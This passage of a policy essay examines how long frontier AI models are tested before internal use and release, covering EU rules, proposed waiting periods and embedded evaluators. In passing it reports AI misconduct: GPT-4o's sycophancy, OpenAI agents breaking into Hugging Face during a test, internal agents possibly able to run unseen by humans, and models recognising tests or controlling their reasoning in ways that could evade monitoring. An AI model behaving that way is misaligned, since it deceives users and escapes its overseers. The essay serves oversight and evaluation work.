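The figures also hold only if every kind of test started on 1 March. If the hacking tests started on 10 April, preview customers had the model for ten days before anyone checked whether it could help them break into computers. First public access and general release can be far apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available 84 days after the public first got a version of it.

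It would therefore be clearer to report a separate testing time for each expansion of access. Outsiders will find the testing time before internal use hardest to calculate, because the start of internal use, unlike a launch, isn't public.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also change a model after its release. Within a year of launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving new training. The update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

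By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked such updates. Staff ran automated question sets and safety tests, experienced employees spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in a comparison with the existing version. OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks only in models that might be at the frontier, and it red-teamed those models and risky new products. An update to the personality of a year-old model would normally not get either kind of testing.

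OpenAI did not say how many days this testing lasted, and more days might not have helped, since some of its expert testers had already said that the model felt slightly off. The launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the automated results looked good and the trial users liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when it can't measure them precisely.

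GPT-4o's one week of catastrophic-risk tests and ten weeks of red-teaming both apply to versions from 2024, so they don't show how long anyone had tested the version people were using in ChatGPT in April 2025. But counting every update as a release would add many short testing times for small changes to the series, and testing would seem to have fallen sharply. It is probably best to list updates separately and compare them only with other updates.

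### Is a staged release a way around testing, or a test?

A suspicious reader will see a staged release as a way to avoid the testing that should precede it. A company that calls a model a "preview" or an "experiment" can give people access while saying that the real launch, and the checks due before it, are still to come. Critics of Google's experimental Gemini made much the same complaint.

OpenAI defends staged access as a cautious test in itself. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with a few users, watch closely and be ready to stop. Limited use of OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, revealed failures that the tests had missed, and the company withdrew access before many people had the model.

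Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public also looks more like caution than evasion. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, compares it with OpenAI's decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 at first because it didn't know what the effects would be. Mythos Preview, by contrast, posed a specific danger, since it could have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software.

The GPT-4o update counts against reading early use as a sign of caution. OpenAI had first tried the new version on a small number of users, in effect a small staged release, and the result was reassuring. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Early use is a useful test only if the company is looking for the right problem. It is also a poor way to discover irreversible harms, because withdrawing a preview doesn't undo an attack that someone has already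 carried out with it.

An outsider can check whether the developer finished its tests for severe harm before the first stage, how many people that stage included, and whether the findings changed what came next. Google rolled out its experimental Gemini to hundreds of millions of users within about ten days, which is hard to call a limited trial. OpenAI did better with its long-horizon model, because it limited access and paused it, but this is based on OpenAI's own account, and the company doesn't disclose how many employees had access.

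Anthropic was more cautious about releasing Mythos Preview to partners than about using it internally. Before the partners got the model, Anthropic spent six weeks finding its faults, retrained it to reduce them, and published a detailed system card that warned where not to use it. But it had made the model widely available to staff after one day of review, and they came to use it with more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. Staff did so mainly because the model was useful, and what Anthropic learned about its risks was partly a by-product of that use.

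### Assessing companies instead of launches

METR has responded to these problems by no longer tying its main risk assessments to launch dates. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) said it would periodically assess each company "as an entity", not one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. It planned to use tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, forecasts, and information requested from the companies.

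The first result was the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They gave METR access to the most capable models inside each company and to non-public information, including how the companies used the models. METR examined what the models could do, whether they behaved as intended, and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without humans knowing.

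This procedure suits the risks METR described in January 2025 because it covers models that have no release date. A company also can't shorten the assessment by moving a launch earlier. The procedure included Google and Meta, whose models don't appear in the list of METR's evaluation reports. METR still tests some models at launch, and the latest listed in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. But METR's current proposal to developers covers three subjects that can matter even when no launch is near: internal incidents, whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

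A periodic assessment can miss events or describe them late. METR's first exercise ran from February to March 2026 and the next from August to October. Between the two exercises, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR published the Frontier Risk Report at least 49 days after the first exercise ended.

A later review took even longer. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them had been low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and an early warning is of limited use if outsiders confirm it almost four months later.

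### Disclosures since October 2026

The review accompanied a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. This access was separate from the employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October.

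METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If that is roughly right, using a model internally has large effects well before its release, because it helps the company build the next model sooner.

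The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models were unreleased. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. In informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence of the actual speed-up, but they show that staff were using the model before its release.

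The first of the three models had existed for at least 97 days when METR published its findings, and the public still didn't have it. If Anthropic releases it, someone could count all of that time as pre-release time. But the month training ended doesn't show when staff first used the model or what tests came before that.

Leaving out unreleased models can change a trend. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi adds that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Testing times calculated from public launches also leave out unreleased models, and the omission matters more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves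 for longer.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

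That reason applies to research methods, but it is much weaker for two dates per model: the day staff began using it and the day the first safety tests began. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new steps on safety and security. If that analysis included both dates, outsiders could calculate how much testing time came before internal use without learning how Anthropic trained the models.

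## Rules and proposals that set a minimum testing period

Even if developers published those two dates for every model, somebody would still have to decide how many days of testing are enough. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests twenty business days. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its chapter on safety and security.

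### The European code's twenty days

Appendix 3.4 of that chapter covers what a developer must give the teams that evaluate its models, including access, information, computing power and time. The teams should have long enough to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, given the risk in question and how new the test method is. The appendix gives a specific length only as an example, treating 20 business days or more as suitable for most of the risks and test methods it covers.

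Later accounts have made the Code's twenty-day figure sound firmer than it is. miclchen quotes the sentence without its opening words, "For example", and Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" twenty days. Signatories promise to allow appropriate time. A developer that allowed ten days would not automatically break the Code, but it would need a reason why ten were enough. The drafters probably left the testing period flexible on purpose, because they set firm deadlines elsewhere. For instance, a signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the European market.

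The twenty days must cover everything from designing the tests to analysing the results. Appendix 3.4 does not set how many of those days evaluators must spend on the released version. The period applies to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market. Earlier in development, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, and these tests need not follow the appendix. The Code therefore sets no minimum wait before a company's own staff start using a model.

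Signatories can't save time by skipping any of the four risks they must assess for every model: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own safety framework in April 2025, but a signatory must still include manipulation in its European assessment.

### When outside evaluators are not needed

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model, with adequate time by the same standard. One of two exceptions allows a developer to go without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

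The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with an older one, called a safe reference model, and has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
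- It knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption should cover small updates and cheaper models, while a new flagship would normally fail the second condition. It also seems hard to use the exemption repeatedly to release a series of slightly stronger models, because a recent model can serve as the reference only if it has gone through the full assessment, and an exempted model has skipped part of it.

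But the rule is lenient about older models. Any model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can be a reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4o, whose tests were compressed into one week, qualifies on the same terms as GPT-4. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped, and the newer model can presumably stay on sale in the meantime.

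### What signing commits a developer to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the Code accompanies, is law. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but sets no minimum number of days. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though the drafters warn that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that haven't signed must show compliance another way.

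Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Signatories also report on their risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office, so the office may learn testing schedules that the public never sees. The Commission would find it hard to fine a company merely for testing for nineteen days, because twenty is only an example. A very short test could still help it argue that an evaluation was inadequate.

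### What evaluators can do with twenty days

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to the sentence miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days "are often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems". A developer could therefore argue that its model is a modest update and needs less time. The standard also can't force a developer to wait. Evaluators could refuse shorter jobs, but when Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic seems to have launched the model on schedule anyway.

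Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time lets evaluators build and repeat their own tests instead of relying on existing ones. They propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest, meant for minor updates and low-risk models, requires at least 20 business days, and the highest requires more. When they published the paper in January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

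Deeper access to a model may partly make up for a short testing window. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. An evaluator who sees only one answer per question will get a score with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities gets the 70 percent directly, without repeating the test. This works less well for agent tasks, where the model takes many steps and no single probability describes the outcome. More documents about the model are a poor substitute for time, because evaluators in a hurry can't read them.

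The model may still change during a long testing window, so a rule could split the period. For example, it could require fifteen business days with a near-final checkpoint and five more with the release version, which should be enough to repeat the automated tests. Neither the Code nor the quoted sentence from AEF-1 splits the period this way.

### American rules on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier models, set no minimum testing period. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, both laws rely on published safety frameworks and on reports about models, risks from internal use, and incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a company could presumably comply by naming the evaluators without giving dates. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make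 much of this approach federal law and override state laws. The post's summary of the bill mentions no testing period either, though thezvi had not yet analysed the bill in full.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

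An auditor can check a testing period only if the developer has committed to one. The big developers' safety frameworks are vague even about whether outside testing will happen. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". If a company wrote twenty business days into its framework, an Illinois auditor might hold it to that. This would let cautious companies make a credible promise, but it would also give other companies a reason to stay vague.

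The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description includes a length of time, so a company could apparently keep the pledge with a visit of any length.

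### A fixed wait before internal use

The European twenty-day period comes before a model goes on the market, which is too late to address the risks of internal use. A longer wait before release could make things worse if the company keeps using the model privately. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use, though its author calls the post unpolished and open to revision.

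annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum wait at the earlier point. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For the next X calendar days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Lawmakers would choose X, starting at 10 days and possibly raising it to 90. She expects longer waits to become necessary because some faults of more capable models are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when one agent works for a very long time.

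The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints became substantially more capable than the last model that completed the waiting period. Models below a certain level of ability would be exempt. Developers that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, but the proposal doesn't specify what it would be.

Training could continue during the wait. She considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. She also worried about "algorithmic overhang", in which better training methods would accumulate during the pause and could then cause a sudden jump in ability.

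Because training continues, the rule would cause a steady lag more than repeated stops. If a developer filed a new checkpoint every week and X were 10, then after the first wait its staff would always use a model 10 to 17 days old. With X at 90, the model would be 90 to 97 days old. An AI Futures Project idea, cited by annawang, would go much further and allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

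Testers could use a minimum testing period to look for rare behaviour. Some of Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour was so rare that testers would have needed at least 300,000 interactions for a good chance of seeing it once. That is 30,000 a day over ten days, or about 3,300 a day over ninety. Automation might make either rate feasible, but the tests would have to resemble real work, including very long sessions.

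Emergencies are an exception. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a patched model that could counter it, the auditor could let staff use that one checkpoint early, for that incident only. The standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time.

One weakness of the proposal is that fixing a fault restarts the wait, because it changes the weights and so gives the model a new hash. If testers found a minor fault on day 80 of 90, the developer would be tempted not to fix it. Annawang mentions that the wait could instead start from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the one staff will use. Repairs would then cause less delay, but someone would have to judge the similarity. Another weakness is that someone has to decide whether a new model is "substantially more capable" before the wait begins, which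 already requires some testing.

A larger gap is that the rule allows safety testing from the first day. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a wait before other internal use would not have prevented the break-in. The filed hash shows that a checkpoint existed on a certain date, but it does not show that anybody tested it during the wait.

A week after the proposal appeared, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a different approach, based on safety reviews with no fixed number of days. A model starts in closed-off research environments and must pass one review before staff may use it for practical work and another before release. OpenAI also thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, which addresses a danger from training and testing that a waiting period does not. A review can be extended if its results raise concerns,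 whereas a fixed waiting period is the same for every model. But OpenAI largely decides for itself when a model has passed, while an auditor could check a filing date without relying on the company's judgement.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Embedded assessment doesn't rely on a single testing period before release. Evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, so they can examine training, internal use and safeguards as well as finished models. Banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors on site. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessments be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a special investigation after any serious incident. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length, but only temporarily.

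The assessments so far vary a great deal in length.

| Evaluators | Company and date | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, one person | Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | The Hugging Face break-in |
| METR, six people | Anthropic, since October 2026 | Meant to be ongoing | Models, incidents and safety practices |
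| Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Four months | Whether models could covertly subvert controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

The second row shows that investigators working inside a company can still face time pressure. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

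In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

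UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly dispute these removals as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out. So far METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restricted. METR will study misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach it. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI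 follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

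The longer stays are hard to compare with the Code's twenty days. Transluce's six weeks contain thirty working days, but it will spend them on OpenAI's alignment tests in general and may have little time for any one model. A long stay also doesn't delay a release by itself, since a company can launch a model while evaluators are still testing it. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

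## Eroding culture or better tools: comparing the cases

The table compares releases whose testing times outsiders can reconstruct with the European Code's example of twenty business days. Figures are in calendar days unless marked otherwise, and most of those for active testing are upper limits. The last column uses the length of active testing where anyone has disclosed it, and the access window otherwise.

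| Release | Evaluator | Access window | Active testing | Version tested | Source | 20 working days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | At most 225 | Undisclosed | Several checkpoints | miclchen | Possibly, as a group |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | At most 28 | Undisclosed | February checkpoint | miclchen | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | 64–73 | Undisclosed | Several checkpoints | miclchen | Yes, as a group |
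| GPT-4o, May 2024 | METR, Apollo Research | 0 | 0 | None before launch | GPT-4o system card | No |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Outside red-teamers | 33–42 | Undisclosed | Several checkpoints | o1 system card | Yes, as a group |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 | 6 | Unclear | miclchen | No |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 15 | 12 | Unclear | miclchen | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | About 7 | Unclear | miclchen | No |
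| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About 7 | 7 | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Outside groups | None known before public access | Undisclosed | Preview 05-06 | Google's technical report | No |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | 15–21 | Earlier checkpoints | miclchen | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Unnamed evaluators | About 7 | Undisclosed | Unclear | Charnock and colleagues | No |
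| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 | 22 | Pre-release checkpoints | miclchen | No, though access does |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | Under 7 | Early snapshot | miclchen | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Undisclosed | Reportedly under 7 | Pre-release snapshot | Charnock and colleagues | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | About 15 | 10–15 | Early checkpoint, then final | miclchen | No |
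| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 | 8 | Early snapshot | miclchen | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | Undisclosed | About 7 | Unclear | miclchen | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Undisclosed | 3 working days | Early snapshot | miclchen | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | Undisclosed | About 7 | Unclear | miclchen | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 | Under 12 | Two early checkpoints | miclchen | No |
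| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | At least 21 | 7 (8 counting both end dates) | Two checkpoints | miclchen | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Undisclosed | 3 | Near-final version | OpenAI | No |

The table has no rows for the full o1, Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders tested for periods that nobody has disclosed.

### What the table supports

Sixteen rows list active testing time before launch for a named evaluator, and none reaches twenty working days. The median is seven calendar days. METR came closest, with at most 22 calendar days (16 weekdays) on GPT-5. The only rows that clearly reach twenty are for large groups of red-teamers, and nobody has published how long any one member worked.

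METR's time with OpenAI's models rose and then fell. It had about a week with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5 (four if access is counted), then 10 to 15 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Charnock and colleagues noticed the rise, writing in January 2026 that some recent evaluations had longer time frames, but they complained that outsiders still tended to get days instead of weeks. METR has not published how long it had with any later OpenAI model, so its time may have since risen or kept falling.

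UK AISI's testing time with Claude models also fell, but only at the last of three data points, when it had three working days with Opus 4.6.

Testing time shows no clear trend when the evaluators are pooled. The median for named evaluators is seven days in both 2025 and 2026. The 2024 median is nine days if only METR's two o1 entries count, and three if the two GPT-4o entries of zero days count as well. The median has therefore either fallen since 2024 or more than doubled, depending on which entries count.

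No series that follows one evaluator shows testing time falling "from months to days". The Financial Times account, relayed by The Decoder and others, compared GPT-4's six months, which included much besides testing, with what anonymous testers said about o3. The best support with dates is OpenAI's outside red-teaming, which lasted at most 225 days before the launch of GPT-4, 64 to 73 days before GPT-4o and 33 to 42 days before the first o1 models. That is a large and steady drop, but it ends at about five weeks, and the table has no comparable figure for later models.

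### Four explanations and their predictions

Shorter testing could have at least four causes, and each of them should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Eroding culture | Fewer tests, more findings that evaluators say lack of time has limited, and launch dates set before the results |
| Better tools | The same or wider coverage in fewer days |
| Smaller steps between releases | Short tests for minor updates and long ones for big jumps in ability |
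| More evaluators sharing the work | Fewer days for each evaluator, but as many or more in total |

The strongest evidence for eroding culture is what the evaluators say about their own results. In 2024 they mostly warned that their tests probably understated what a model could do. By 2026 the warnings were more serious. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its results on GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence in either direction. UK AISI could not finish its planned tests of Astra. Some of this change comes from models recognising tests, which would make a day of testing less informative even at a very careful company. But a careful company would presumably respond by allowing more days, and the table shows no sign of that.

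The evidence fits the other two predictions less well. OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date before it had the test results, but in 2026 it paused work on Astra after a few days of internal tests and reportedly shelved Astra's successor. Developers also haven't generally cut back their own tests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, but it has since added alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. It also retired two biology evaluations and added three new ones for Astra. Anthropic's internal audits grew from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

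The record of changes to Astra's system card shows small signs of hurry. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its corrections, and an error in a health test isn't evidence of errors in the hacking tests. But the company could have made these checks before the launch.

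Better tools explain the developers' internal testing fairly well. In its replay of more than 54,000 coding sessions with Astra, OpenAI used another model to simulate the software's responses. A judging model, asked which of two versions of a session was real, picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for a perfect imitation. Collecting that many sessions from actual use would take weeks and expose real systems to whatever the model did. The method is imperfect, since Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76 percent of the original ones.

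Better tools are a poor explanation for shorter testing by outsiders. Apollo completed 30,000 runs of one task on Astra and still couldn't draw a conclusion. If tools had made up for the lost time, evaluators would have stopped complaining about it. A developer's tools also don't speed up an outsider's work unless the developer shares them. OpenAI did some of this when it gave METR a setup guide for its agent software.

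METR's coverage also narrowed between two releases. For GPT-5, METR examined the dangers of automated AI research, models that spread on their own, and sabotage. For Codex-Max, it had roughly half to two thirds as much time and left out sabotage. This counts against better tools as the explanation for the shorter testing, although METR did not attribute the omission to a lack of time.

Codex-Max and GPT-4o fit the third explanation better. Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5, and GPT-4o's text abilities were close to those of an existing model. Astra doesn't fit. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, but Apollo had three days with it, tied with UK AISI's three working days on Opus 4.6 for the shortest active testing time in the table. If OpenAI matched outside testing to the size of the step, Apollo should have had longer with Astra than METR had with GPT-5.

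UK AISI and CAISI together spent about 11 working days testing Opus 4.5 and about eight testing Opus 4.6. Apollo also tested Opus 4.6, so the total did not fall if Apollo spent at least three days on it. The number of outside organisations testing OpenAI's models hasn't clearly grown. Five are on record for o3 and at least four for Astra, including Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist hidden instructions in the material they read.

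Testing time can shrink even when the total number of evaluator-days stays the same, because every evaluator has to get its software working with the new model. If that takes s days, n evaluators with w days each have n × (w − s) days left for testing. With three days of setup, one evaluator with 20 days has 17 left, while four evaluators with five days each have eight between them. Several short evaluations bring in more kinds of expertise, so they make sense when the evaluators look for different dangers, but they are a poor way to search deeply for one danger.

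No single explanation fits every row. Better tools explain much of what happened inside the companies, and smaller steps explain some of the shorter outside tests, but neither explains why outsiders got so little time with Astra. The best case for eroding culture is therefore narrower than the one in the press. It is that companies leave outside testers too little time when a model is both important and hard to test. The Claude entries suggest that Anthropic was already doing this in early 2025.

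### Fewer days per release, more days per year

Developers also release models more often than they used to, which makes testing time per release harder to interpret. Suppose a developer releases three models in one year and gives an evaluator 20 working days with each. The next year it releases eight and gives the evaluator 10 days with each. Testing time per release has halved, but the evaluator's total has risen from 60 days to 80.

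Something similar happened with METR and OpenAI, except that the time per release also rose for a while. In 2024, METR had at most 12 days with o1-mini, six overlapping days with o1-preview, none with GPT-4o before its launch, and an undisclosed time with the full o1. In 2025, it had 54 to 65 days across four releases: 7 for GPT-4.5, 15 to 21 for o3 and o4-mini, 22 for GPT-5, and 10 to 15 for Codex-Max. Unless METR had the full o1 for an unusually long time, its yearly total grew severalfold.

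Which of the two counts matters depends on how much of an evaluator's knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Software and practice tasks carry over well. If each release is a small step from the last, an evaluator who has spent 60 days with the model family already knows most of what there is to know about the newest model, and ten more days may be plenty.

A new model can also show a trait much more strongly than its predecessor. UK AISI measured how often models obeyed instructions about the form of their private reasoning, a skill that could help a model hide its intentions from anyone monitoring that reasoning. According to results published by OpenAI, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released about ten weeks earlier, complied in 48 percent. Evaluators had to test Astra itself to discover this, no matter how long they had tested Sol.

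Frequent releases also wear out the testers. An evaluator with eight launches a year has to read the results, debug the tests and write a report for each one, often with the next already waiting. Total testing time per year can rise even as evaluators lose the time between launches that they would use to design new tests.

### What automation shortens and what it doesn't

Suppose a full evaluation once took T days, and automation makes a share p of that work k times faster. The evaluation now takes T × (1 − p + p/k) days. If T is 20 days, p is 60 percent and k is 10, it takes 20 × (0.4 + 0.06), or 9.2 days. Even if the automated work took no time, the evaluation would take eight days, because the other 40 percent of the work would take as long as before.

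By the same formula, automation alone can shorten a 20-day evaluation to seven days only if computers can do at least 65 percent of the original work, and to three days only if they can do at least 85 percent.

Computers are good at running and marking question sets, repeating agent tasks many times at once, attacking a model with known jailbreaks and searching transcripts for cheating. UK AISI's work on Astra shows the rough limits of this automation. In its limited time, UK AISI completed four tests of how well people could monitor the model, none of which had the model act as an agent. One of these, a quick test, found an alarming jump in the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen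 some of the problems in training.

The quick tests showed that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. UK AISI could not finish the slower agent tests, which would have measured how much those abilities mattered in practice. It made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

Tests on long agent tasks are hard to speed up through automation because the steps in each task come one after another. A computer can run a thousand attempts in parallel, but if one attempt takes two days, the first results arrive after two days. If a tool turns out to be broken, the evaluator loses those days and starts again. The minimum testing time grows as models take on longer tasks.

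Designing new tests is slow for a different reason. An evaluator has to think of a danger, build a situation in which it could appear, and check that a failure means what it seems to mean. Evaluators can do much of this before they get access to the model, which is the best defense of short windows. But old tests become less useful over time. OpenAI used four sets of questions to judge whether Astra could help novices make known biological weapons, and it says two of them may no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Replacing them takes people with years of laboratory experience.

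Interpreting the results also takes judgement. On one of those sets, Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, below the experts' 80 percent. It also refused many questions, and counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90 percent. Whether Astra beat the experts depends on how evaluators count the refusals, a question that more computing power can't settle.

Demand for slow testing may well grow. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol more for ability than for its aims because it thinks limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control, but it expects aims to matter more as models improve. Testing aims requires believable situations, which evaluators can't create just by running old tests faster.

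### A trial too long for any access window

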